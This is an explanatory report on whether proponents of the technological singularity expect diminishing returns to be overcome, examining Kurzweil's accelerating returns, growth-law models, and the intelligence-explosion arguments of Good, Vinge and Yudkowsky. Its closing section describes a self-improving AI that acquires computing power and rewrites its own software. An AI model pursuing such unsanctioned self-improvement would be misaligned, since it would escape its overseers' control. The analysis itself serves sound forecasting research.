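# Do proponents of the technological singularity expect diminishing returns to be overcome?

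## What diminishing returns and the singularity mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes too fast for unaided humans to follow, usually because of machine intelligence. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress so rapid that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word in 1983 and again in a 1993 essay. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he predicted the singularity for 2045.

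Diminishing returns is a much older idea. In 1815, David Ricardo, Thomas Malthus and other economists applied it to farmland, arguing that as farmers moved on to poorer land, each extra effort brought in less grain. In research and technology, it means that each further step takes more resources than the last. Proponents of the singularity have published several different answers to this problem since the statistician I. J. Good wrote on the subject in 1965, though critics often say they ignore it. Some expect new technologies to replace exhausted ones, and some expect self-improving machines not to follow the pattern of past human research. Others say their conclusion applies only if returns hold up, or assume that returns diminish and argue that research effort will grow fast enough to compensate. These answers are hard to compare, partly because people use both "diminishing returns" and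 "singularity" to mean several things.

### Five things people call diminishing returns

In the textbook sense, diminishing returns apply to a single input. If a factory keeps hiring workers without adding floor space or machines, each extra worker eventually adds less output than the one before, though total output still rises. The remedy is to add more of the inputs that have become scarce. In AI research, the researchers correspond to the workers and computer chips to the floor space. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the outcome as depending on how well extra research labour can substitute for extra compute, the quantity of computation available for training, running and experimenting on AI systems. If labour is a poor substitute, a fixed stock of chips limits effective research effort, and adding automated researchers cannot raise that limit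 because they would be waiting to run the same experiments.

Falling research productivity is a different problem, because adding more of every input does not solve it. Research productivity is the progress that a unit of research effort brings, and it falls because earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish bite within minutes, while later ones are warier and live deeper. One of his examples is agriculture, where rich countries raised research spending by over sixty percent between 1971 and 1991 while growth in crop yields dropped by fifteen percent. Thorstad's claim is about how much progress a given amount of research brings, not how much research people or machines will do.

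A single technology often follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off towards a limit. The standard equation is dS/dt = kS − kS²/K, where S is the level of the technology, k its initial growth rate and K the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, the technology still grows at 90 percent of its initial rate, so the data up to that point look almost exponential. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists ceilings that apply only to particular methods. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computation. When one method reaches its ceiling, progress in the field can continue if another method is ready, as Kurzweil expects.

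Diminishing returns can also describe the relation between computation and performance. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in compute brought only linear gains, so each tenfold increase improved performance by the same amount. (In deep learning, researchers usually find a power law instead, with error falling as a small power of compute.) This sense of diminishing returns depends more than the others on how performance is measured. Ord points out that the Elo rating in chess is itself the logarithm of a quantity that gives the odds of one player beating another, so a steady rise in Elo is also exponential growth in the odds of winning. Those odds meet Thorstad's challenge to defenders of the singularity to produce a measure of performance that rises exponentially,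 but they may not be the measure that matters. For an intelligence explosion, the relevant measure is presumably how much AI research a system can do, which neither Elo ratings nor winning odds capture.

Hardly anyone disputes that absolute physical limits exist. Thorstad notes that transistors in the best circuits are already only about ten times the diameter of an atom. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think that an intelligence explosion could happen, but they accept in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI progress must eventually run into computational and physical limits. The open question is how far away those limits are. Most of what singularity authors predict would still be possible if the limits were a million times above present technology, but not if they were just above it.

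### Two singularity claims

Thorstad breaks any singularity claim into three parts: a quantity, a period of accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. The main versions differ in the quantity. Kurzweil's is technology in general, and he extends long historical curves of accelerating technological change into the future. Good's is machine intelligence, which grows as each generation of systems designs a better one. He called the result an intelligence explosion. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that these two pictures do not fit together well, since Kurzweil's curves stay on the same path after machines overtake humans, while Good expected an upswing at that point.

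These two ideas of the singularity are vulnerable to different kinds of diminishing returns. The main risk to a forecast based on technology in general is that existing S-curves flatten and no new ones replace them. An intelligence explosion is threatened by falling research productivity, because the self-improvement loop slows if the next improvement gets harder to make faster than the designers get better.

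"Accelerating" can also mean different things. Exponential growth adds a larger amount each year, but its percentage rate never changes, and it can be slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Writers who speak of an explosion mostly mean that the percentage rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Chan and colleagues mean an acceleration that would compress years of AI progress into months or less. The extreme case is hyperbolic growth, in which the equation goes to infinity at a finite date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen; people in the field typically expect growth to stop following the equation before then.

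Recursive self-improvement, another common phrase, is not a synonym for any of these terms. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, say its conflicting definitions cause much confusion. Ord uses it for anything from AI systems slightly helping human researchers to full automation, including cases where the gains quickly fade.

In this report, a proponent is an author who argues in print that either kind of singularity is likely or at least a serious possibility. This includes authors who look forward to the event, as Kurzweil does, and those who warn that it could end in human extinction, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does. It also includes Chan and colleagues, more than twenty researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies who want governments to prepare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is included too, because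 it calls hyperbolic growth in AI software plausible, though it acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive. An economist who only works out the conditions for explosive growth, without taking a view on whether they hold, is not a proponent. This definition favours people who write carefully, so it probably makes proponents look more thoughtful about diminishing returns than enthusiasts in general are.

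### The growth law

Much of the quantitative argument runs through one equation. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) treats it as the starting point for the study of returns to research:

dS/dt = c · R^λ · S^(1−β)

S is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to added effort at any one time. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. With λ = 0.6, they make only about one and a half times as much, because they duplicate one another's work or cannot divide the task cleanly. The exponent β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by S gives technology's percentage growth rate, c · R^λ · S^(−β). If β = 0.5 and research effort stays constant, each doubling of technology cuts that rate to 71 percent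 of its previous level.

A λ below 1 therefore means diminishing returns in the textbook sense, and a β above zero means falling research productivity. The equation does not include S-curves or physical limits, so modelling a ceiling requires an extra term. Ord notes that in models of this form, diminishing returns alone can never stop growth, which he regards as a by-product of the simple mathematics.

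The ratio r = λ/β is called the "returns to research effort". If research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually does too. At that point the gain from extra research exactly cancels the rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of S. This makes r the number of doublings of technology per doubling of research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole, which makes r about 0.31. If research effort grew 4 percent a year, technology would then grow 1.25 percent a year for as long as the growth in effort lasted, even though ideas would keep getting harder to find.

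If AI does the research that improves AI, and S measures how efficiently AI systems run, then doubling S lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so R grows in proportion to S. Putting that into the equation makes dS/dt proportional to S^(1+λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1. (Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, but the threshold is the same.) The table shows four cases, each with a first doubling that takes one year.

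| Research effort | λ and β | r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Researcher-years per doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | β = 0 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| Fixed | β = 0.5 | – | 1.41 | 1.41 | 75 years |
| Grows with S | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 2.14 | 13.9 years |
| Grows with S | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 1.87 | 7.5 years |

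With a fixed research staff and β = 0.5, progress that would have taken ten years takes seventy-five. Feedback from AI shortens the time a great deal even when r is 0.8, although the doublings still lengthen slowly. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before, and the infinite series of doublings, including the first, takes 14.9 years in total. This is hyperbolic growth, and the equation must stop describing anything real before the 14.9 years are over.

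In the accelerating case, each doubling of the technology takes 1.87 times as many researcher-years as the one before, which is a severe case of diminishing returns by any ordinary standard. Progress still speeds up because the workforce doubles whenever the technology does. After ten doublings, research effort is 1,024 times what it was and percentage growth per researcher has fallen to 1/512 of its starting value, so progress is twice as fast as at the start. The doublings speed up as long as each one takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

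A fairly small change in λ separates the last two cases, and estimates of r for AI research are uncertain enough to allow values above or below 1. The outcome depends just as much on the assumption that R grows in proportion to S, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable when S stands for more capable systems instead of cheaper ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits r into an efficiency return and a capability return, and concludes that an explosion driven by software alone needs both to exceed 1.

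### What "overcome" could mean

Someone who expects diminishing returns to be overcome might mean that progress will abolish them, postpone them or outpace them.

Abolishing diminishing returns would mean that ideas stop getting harder to find, with β at zero or below. At zero, a constant research staff produces steady exponential growth. Below zero, growth accelerates, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* notes the awkward consequence that a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI. That is hard to reconcile with the falling research productivity that Thorstad reports in one field after another. Anyone who claims that research by machines would escape diminishing returns needs to explain why it would differ from research by humans, and Good's successors have tried to do so.

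Saying that diminishing returns can be postponed is a weaker claim than saying they can be overcome. On this view, returns still fall within each method, but a new method restarts growth before the old one levels off. Kurzweil describes technological change this way. Postponement requires new methods to keep arriving in time, and it can last only until growth reaches physical limits.

The table shows outpacing when r is 1.2. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use "overcomes" in this sense in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. They combine a technological feedback loop, in which research sectors improve one another, with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* likewise assumes that each further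 improvement in AI requires more research effort than the last. Both papers' equations already account for ideas getting harder to find, so stronger objections would be that r is below 1 or that research effort will not keep pace with the technology.

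## Kurzweil: each technology reaches its limit and another replaces it

Kurzweil accepts that every technology runs into diminishing returns, but he expects a different one to take over each time, so that progress as a whole keeps speeding up. He set out this argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and his later books, including *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and replies to critics mostly build on it. The essay ranges from the first living cells to the far future, but most of its numbers concern the price of computing.

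### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which the products of one stage help to create the next. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so each improvement speeds up the next. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, and Kurzweil thinks this makes the growth rate itself grow. Any single method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and eventually exhausts its potential. Engineers then switch to a new paradigm, and the exponential growth continues.

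Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is compatible with the economist's idea of diminishing returns. Kurzweil uses "returns" to mean the speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power of a technology, and he tracks them over time. Returns in this sense could double every year even if each doubling took twice as many engineers as the one before. He offers no data on research effort, so we can't tell from his curves whether research productivity was falling while computers improved. Economists have since found that it fell steeply for chips.

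His main evidence is a plot of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy in constant dollars. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

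The machines belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last. Kurzweil therefore thought the end of Moore's law would not matter much. He predicted it would end "no later than the year 2019", when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to follow as the sixth paradigm. Carbon nanotubes were his leading candidate, and he also listed optical, DNA and quantum computing.

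He extends the law beyond computers, with similar curves for DNA sequencing, memory, communications and the number of internet hosts. He estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and concludes that progress in the twenty-first century will equal about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Steady doubling every ten years would give nearly 15,000, but he gets more because he thinks the doubling time is also shrinking. Both figures are hard to interpret because there is no agreed unit for measuring progress.

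Kurzweil also raises the usual objection to exponential forecasts, that growth stops when resources run short, as when rabbits arriving in Australia multiply exponentially until they lack food and space. He answers that technology draws on "relatively unbounded" resources: the tools left by the previous stage and the variety of human ingenuity and market conditions. He accepts one hard limit, the amount of intelligence that matter and energy can support. He expects that it will not constrain technology this century but will become an issue within a couple of centuries.

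### Why a replacement should arrive in time

Kurzweil's series of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if new paradigms arrive regularly and keep bringing large enough gains. Suppose that each paradigm raises the ceiling a thousandfold and a new one takes over every twenty years. Average growth is then 41 percent a year. If each paradigm instead takes a quarter longer to run its course than the one before, average growth falls to 15 percent a year during the fifth, even though each still brings a thousandfold gain. Growth would also slow if paradigms arrived every twenty years but each raised the ceiling by a smaller factor than the last.

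In *One Half of an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil (2001) says that the pressure to find a new paradigm rises as the limits of the current one become apparent. For example, transistors took over when engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further and still hold a vacuum inside them. He adds that dozens of three-dimensional computing projects were already under way, some with small working systems.

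Demand for better technology plausibly explains why people look for replacements. It is a weaker reason to think they will find one, since demand does not make a technology physically possible. Kurzweil counts at least four successful changes of paradigm in computing, which gives his view some support. But four is a small sample, and people study computing because it kept improving. The physicist Theodore Modis has argued that the whole series of paradigms may be part of a larger S-curve.

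Replying to the writer Kevin Kelly's criticism of his charts, Kurzweil (2006) agreed in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that nobody should extend a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. He thought the extension could be valid with an ordinary time axis, provided that the paradigms needed to support it "are available and will not saturate". On this reading, the law is a summary of past replacements, and any forecast has to rest on an examination of the technologies that come next. Kurzweil examines them at length, so his forecast depends on how well he judges nanotubes and the other candidates.

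### The model behind the law

Kurzweil backs the law with a small mathematical model. V is computer power per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

V = C1 · W

dW/dt = C2 · V

More knowledge makes better computers, and better computers add to knowledge faster. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C1 · C2 · W, so knowledge grows exponentially and computer power grows with it. (The 2001 essay writes the second equation as an integral that starts from zero knowledge, in which case knowledge would stay at zero. A version from 2005 adds the missing starting stock.)

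The exponential comes entirely from V being proportional to W. Kurzweil calls this assumption conservative, because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. A better wiring method and a better processor design each raise speed by their own factor, so their combined gain is larger than the sum of their separate gains. But whether V is proportional to W also depends on how much new knowledge each innovation requires. Suppose every innovation raises computer power by 10 percent. If each also requires a stock of knowledge 10 percent larger, V is proportional to W, as Kurzweil assumes. If each requires a stock 20 percent larger, V rises only as W to the power 0.52, even though the innovations still multiply one another's effects.

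Replacing the first equation with V = C1 · W^p allows for this. Knowledge then follows dW/dt = C1 · C2 · W^p, and for p below 1 the solution is

W = [W0^(1−p) + (1−p) · C1 · C2 · t]^(1/(1−p))

where W0 is the starting stock. After a while knowledge grows as t^(1/(1−p)) and computer power as t^(p/(1−p)). This is polynomial growth: computer power rises as a fixed power of time, and its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. The table shows the difference, again with a first doubling that takes one year.

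| p | Long-run growth of computer power | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | In proportion to t | 2.00 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | As t⁴ | 1.19 | 24.6 years |
| 0.9 | As t⁹ | 1.08 | 14.5 years |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.1 | Infinite at a finite date | 0.94 | 7.7 years |

The exponent p is the same as the returns parameter r, because it is how many times computer power doubles each time accumulated knowledge doubles. Kurzweil's model therefore sets r at exactly 1, the threshold between slowing down and speeding up. A modest shortfall makes little difference over a few doublings, but at p = 0.5 the forecast fails. At p = 0.9, ten doublings take 14.5 years instead of ten, which would be hard to distinguish from exponential growth in noisy data.

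In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) considers knowledge, W, growing at a rate of W^a with exponents above 1. He rejects these exponents because they lead to infinite knowledge at a finite date, while matter and energy are apparently finite. He never tries an exponent below 1, which would represent diminishing returns. His equations therefore leave out diminishing returns, although his account of individual technologies includes them.

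### Growing budgets and the second exponential

With p at 1 the model gives a constant doubling time, and Kurzweil's data showed doubling times getting shorter. To explain that, he brings in N, the amount people spend on computation, and assumes that it also grows exponentially. The second equation becomes dW/dt = C2 · N · V. If spending grows at rate g and computer power at first grows at rate k, the solution is

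V = V0 · exp[(k/g) · (e^(gt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself rises by a fixed percentage each year. The 2001 essay also claims a double exponential, but its printed formula is V = Ca · (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t). Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so the formula reduces to growth of the form exp(t²), whose growth rate rises linearly. If the growth rate doubled between year 50 and year 100, it would double again by year 200 under exp(t²), but quadruple by then under a double exponential. The 2005 appendix solves the equation correctly.

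The slip does not affect Kurzweil's forecasts, because he took them from a curve fitted to the machines, and that curve is a double exponential:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The curve implies doubling times of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000, which roughly match the three, two and one years Kurzweil reports. In 2001 he put the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Extending the curve gives his forecasts that $1,000 would buy that capacity around 2023 and the capacity of ten billion brains around 2049. If growth had stayed at the curve's rate for 2000, the dates would have been about 2028 and 2068, so the assumption that growth keeps accelerating brings the later date forward by nearly two decades. Kurzweil also changes the measure from 2000 onwards, counting the simpler calculations that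 neural networks use, which he thought at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones.

On a curve this steep, the difficulty of a goal makes little difference to when it is reached. In the appendix, Kurzweil gives 10^16 calculations per second for reproducing what the brain does and about 10^19 for simulating its neurons in detail. The curve reaches the second figure only about nine years after the first. In the polynomial case with p = 0.5, by contrast, a goal a thousand times as demanding takes about a thousand times as long.

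Rising spending can preserve part of Kurzweil's conclusion when returns diminish. With p below 1 and spending growing at rate g, computer power eventually grows exponentially at the rate g · p/(1−p). At p = 0.8 this is four times the growth rate of spending, so computer power would double every year if budgets doubled every four years. At p = 0.5 it would double only as often as budgets did. In both cases growth is exponential, but without Kurzweil's second exponential. It would slow to polynomial growth once spending levelled off, which would have to happen if the economy stopped growing and computing's share of it stopped rising.

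Kurzweil would presumably reply that better computers make the economy grow, since he writes in the appendix that the growing power of technology produces economic growth. But his equations leave out that link. In his wording of the law, success attracts money, but in the model spending grows at a fixed rate regardless of progress in computers. Adding the feedback strengthens his case. If spending rises as V^q, computer power accelerates whenever p · (1 + q) is above 1. At p = 0.8, that requires spending to rise by more than about 19 percent for each doubling of computer power. Davidson and colleagues' economic loop works in much the same way. Kurzweil could have used this feedback to argue that growing effort outpaces diminishing returns, but he did not.

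He instead derives the double exponential in a different way. He suggests that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of its size, so knowledge (W) might grow at the rate W + W · ln W. This does give a double exponential, but it assumes that each piece of knowledge becomes more productive as the stock grows, while critics who point to diminishing returns believe the opposite.

### Selected data and bounded trends

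In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier (2000), a pioneer of virtual reality, doubted that the curves were evidence of a general pattern and asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points that fitted the curve he wanted. A pessimist could start with Sputnik, continue through Apollo and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the time, and argue that space exploration was winding down. Lanier did not believe that extrapolation either. He thought history contained many exponential processes, most of them local and bounded. Dinosaurs, for example, grew larger in something like an arms race, but they could not have grown without limit, and when the race ended, other races replaced it.

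Kurzweil answered that adding more machines to his charts made the trend clearer, and he asked whether Lanier really imagined that some device from 1901 offered better value than those of 2001. That shows computers improved enormously, which Lanier had not denied. It does not show that the rate of improvement was itself rising, and the dates for 2049 and beyond depend heavily on that. A better test would be to fix a rule for choosing machines in advance and see whether the upward bend survives. (Choosing famous machines probably matters less for the slope than for the level, since machines in every period became famous partly for being fast or cheap.)

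Kurzweil had a better reply about the dinosaurs. He wrote that greater size may or may not help an animal, whereas cheaper computing is always an advantage. People therefore always have a reason to look for the next improvement, which is not true of every trend. But this incentive does not remove physical limits, and Lanier's point was partly about limits.

Transport was a harder case for Kurzweil, who conceded that it was at the top of an S-curve. He said this was because communication had met much of the need for travel, leaving little pressure for a new paradigm. That may be true, but he also said in this reply that exponential growth applies specifically to the processing and movement of information. Earlier the same year he had written that the law "applies to all of technology". The narrower version is easier to defend, because engineers can represent information in many physical media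 and replace one medium with another. It also covers much less of the economy. It would exclude Thorstad's example of agricultural research, except where cheaper information can take over part of the work.

Lanier also wrote that computers were getting bigger and faster, but that computer science did not necessarily improve at the same pace. Kurzweil replied that software improves exponentially too, but more slowly, with productivity doubling about every six years compared with one year for hardware. He based this on his own companies, where three or four people could do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. This is roughly consistent with his estimated rate, which gives an eighteenfold gain over 25 years, but the evidence is one manager's impression of his own teams. If his estimate is right, software improves far more slowly than hardware,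 which is awkward for a forecast of machine intelligence that depends on both.

Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher, reviewed the different versions of Moore's law in a 2002 article in the journal *First Monday* and concluded that the common ones had not held over the previous decades. He also examined Kurzweil's longer curve. Kurzweil replied in 2003 that Moore's law was only one paradigm and that his claim concerned the cost of computation across all paradigms. The distinction is fair, because irregularities in transistor counts do not refute a trend in speed per dollar. But it makes his claim depend more on comparisons across the whole century, which are much less precise. A census tabulator and a personal computer do such different work that any single figure for their relative speed involves a good deal of judgement.

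### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the challenge closest to the modern argument about research productivity. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) accepted that a singularity might occur one day but rejected Kurzweil's timetable. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought understanding the brain in detail would need a massive acceleration in brain science.

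Allen and Greaves expected the opposite. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, and Allen and Greaves call the resulting slowdown the "complexity brake". They also describe discovery as irregular, with occasional insights between long periods of laboratory work, and sometimes a new theory that forces researchers to reconsider what they thought they had settled. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast the brain with a computer, which has billions of identical transistors. They argue that evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job.

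The complexity brake is a claim that β in the growth law is above zero, so each advance makes the next one harder. Kurzweil's model has no such term beyond what setting r to 1 implies. But Allen and Greaves do not estimate the size of the effect, so their examples make a slowdown plausible without establishing one.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, because Allen cited only the 2001 essay. He also repeated an argument about the brain that he had already made to Lanier and Kelly. The argument is that the human genome contains little information once the repetitions are removed. He estimated 23 million bytes in 2001, less than the program Microsoft Word, and 30 to 100 million in 2006. The brain's wiring holds perhaps a million times more information than the genome. Kurzweil concluded that the wiring must come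 from fairly simple rules applied repeatedly, with a large element of chance and learning, and that scientists would only have to discover the rules.

This is a good argument against the idea that every circuit in the brain has its own design, but a weaker one about how long it will take to understand the brain. A short set of rules can be very hard to work out from its results, and the genome works inside a cell and a body that researchers would also have to understand. Kurzweil relied on the tools getting better, and claimed that the speed and cost-effectiveness of brain scanning doubled every year. More data helps, but Allen and Greaves were writing about understanding, which may not grow in proportion to data.

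In 2006 Kurzweil expected researchers to work out the operating principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years. That time has passed and neuroscientists are still far from doing so, so on brain science Allen and Greaves look closer to the truth. AI has meanwhile advanced mainly by training large neural networks on data, which does not require a detailed understanding of the brain. Kurzweil had allowed for this, telling Lanier that reverse-engineering the brain was not the only route and that self-organising methods could produce behaviour their designers did not foresee. One could see this as a small example of his general thesis, because a different method took over from one that had stalled. But it was not the replacement he had argued for in most detail, which is a reason to be cautious about his ability to predict which paradigm comes next.

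### What the later books keep

The core of the argument has stayed the same. *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2004) again described the feedback from one generation of tools to the next. In a chapter of responses to critics, *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) addresses the objection that exponential trends do not last forever, under the heading "The Criticism from Malthus". Kurzweil answers in the next part, "A Virtually Unlimited Limit", that there is a limit but it is very far above us. He also halved his estimate of the brain's capacity to 10^16 calculations per second but kept the same dates, which is reasonable on his curve because a factor of two makes a difference of less than a year. For the book's fifteenth anniversary, he reissued the mathematics of the law with a selection of his essays.

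*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps Kurzweil's two best-known dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. It again presents the falling price of computation as the driving force. It explains the law of accelerating returns through feedback in information technologies, where each advance makes the next easier to design. Critics who point to falling research productivity dispute that advances have this effect.

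## Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky: self-improving minds need not follow the human record

Kurzweil extends curves that human engineers produced. I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought such curves would stop being reliable guides once machines did the engineering, because the designers would then improve along with their designs. Even then, progress speeds up only if the designers improve faster than the problems get harder. Good left this condition out of his famous argument. Vinge described how it might fail, and Yudkowsky argued at length that it probably holds.

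### An argument with no rate of return

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Most of the paper is about how brains store memory and meaning, which he thought people would have to understand better before they could build an ultraintelligent machine. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

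Good's argument doesn't specify how much better each machine would be than its designer. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 50 percent better, which designs one 25 percent better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than its designer, as the argument requires, but none reaches 2.4 times the level of the first. An explosion needs gains that don't shrink this quickly and don't take longer and longer to find. The philosopher David Chalmers later made this condition explicit as the proportionality thesis. Good had a strong reason to doubt that machine designers would share human limits, but his premises don't establish that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

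### How Vinge thought the singularity could fail

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He compared the change to the appearance of humans. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection can test changes in the real world, while people can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests even faster would speed up progress again, including progress in making more intelligent machines.

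In the same essay, Vinge describes how the singularity might never happen. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the raw power of the brain within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computation than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of the time could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvements. People would have very powerful computers but be unable to improve them. He thought this would probably be seen as a golden age, though it would also be "an end of progress".

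Vinge expected human designers to run into diminishing returns. His forecast depends on computers becoming good enough to take over the design work before it gets too complicated for people.

Vinge returned to the subject in several later talks. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he warned programmers against trusting any trend extrapolation and offered four scenarios instead. In one of them, hardware growth saturates, either because engineers run out of inventiveness or because programmers cannot manage complexity above some limit. One possible symptom he listed was "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware effectiveness. On this rule, improving hardware from a thousand units to a million would double the maximum effectiveness of software, and doubling it again would take a further millionfold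 improvement in hardware.

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described how Kurzweil's feedback loop might run in reverse. In his scenario, ambitious software projects fail, so customers stop wanting more advanced hardware, and manufacturers slow down even though no physical barrier is in sight. Basic research in materials then stagnates, partly because scientists no longer get new generations of computers.

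In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", but the most likely outcome apart from a catastrophe. He gave no calculation for that judgement and no argument that software would escape the logarithmic rule. He identified the problem clearly but thought it probably would not prevent the singularity.

### The reactor and the three cases

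In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn Good's claim into a question about rates. A mind can use its thinking to get more computing power, run faster or improve its own algorithms, and then use the extra thinking to do so again. He calls the gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

He introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces by causing fissions. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. Those 14 doublings multiplied the level by about 16,000.

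The growth was this slow only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946, too low for the reaction to sustain itself. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

Yudkowsky does not claim that minds behave like uranium. The reactor helps him separate the size of a return from the delay before anyone can reinvest it. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory faces a long delay, whereas one that rewrites its own software or rents existing computers can reinvest almost at once. (His k is not the same as r in the growth law. A constant k above 1 gives exponential growth, while r above 1 makes the percentage growth rate itself rise. An AI's k could also rise as the AI improved,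 which would have a similar effect.)

He then sketches three cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Most interesting tasks in computer science take exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, and researchers soon use up the easy discoveries. An AI that spends w units of work improving itself therefore gets back only log(w), and reinvesting this brings the return to log(w + log(w)). With natural logarithms and w = 1,000, reinvestment raises the return only from 6.908 to 6.915, and another round adds less than 0.00001.

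This formula somewhat understates the AI's progress, because it counts the return as a one-time addition of work, and an improved AI would presumably keep working at its new level. Suppose instead that it does log(W) units of work every hour, where W is all the work done so far. Starting from W = 1,000, its hourly output rises from 6.9 to 9.1 after a thousand hours and to 11.6 after ten thousand. The AI never stops improving, but its growth is far from explosive, so logarithmic returns produce a fizzle under either formula.

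In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while inventive people reinvested their gains, and Yudkowsky imagines someone arguing that replacing brains with silicon would not change this. No single AI would contribute much compared with billions of people, but AIs would speed up growth as they took over more of the work. He attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year, instead of the current fifteen years or so.

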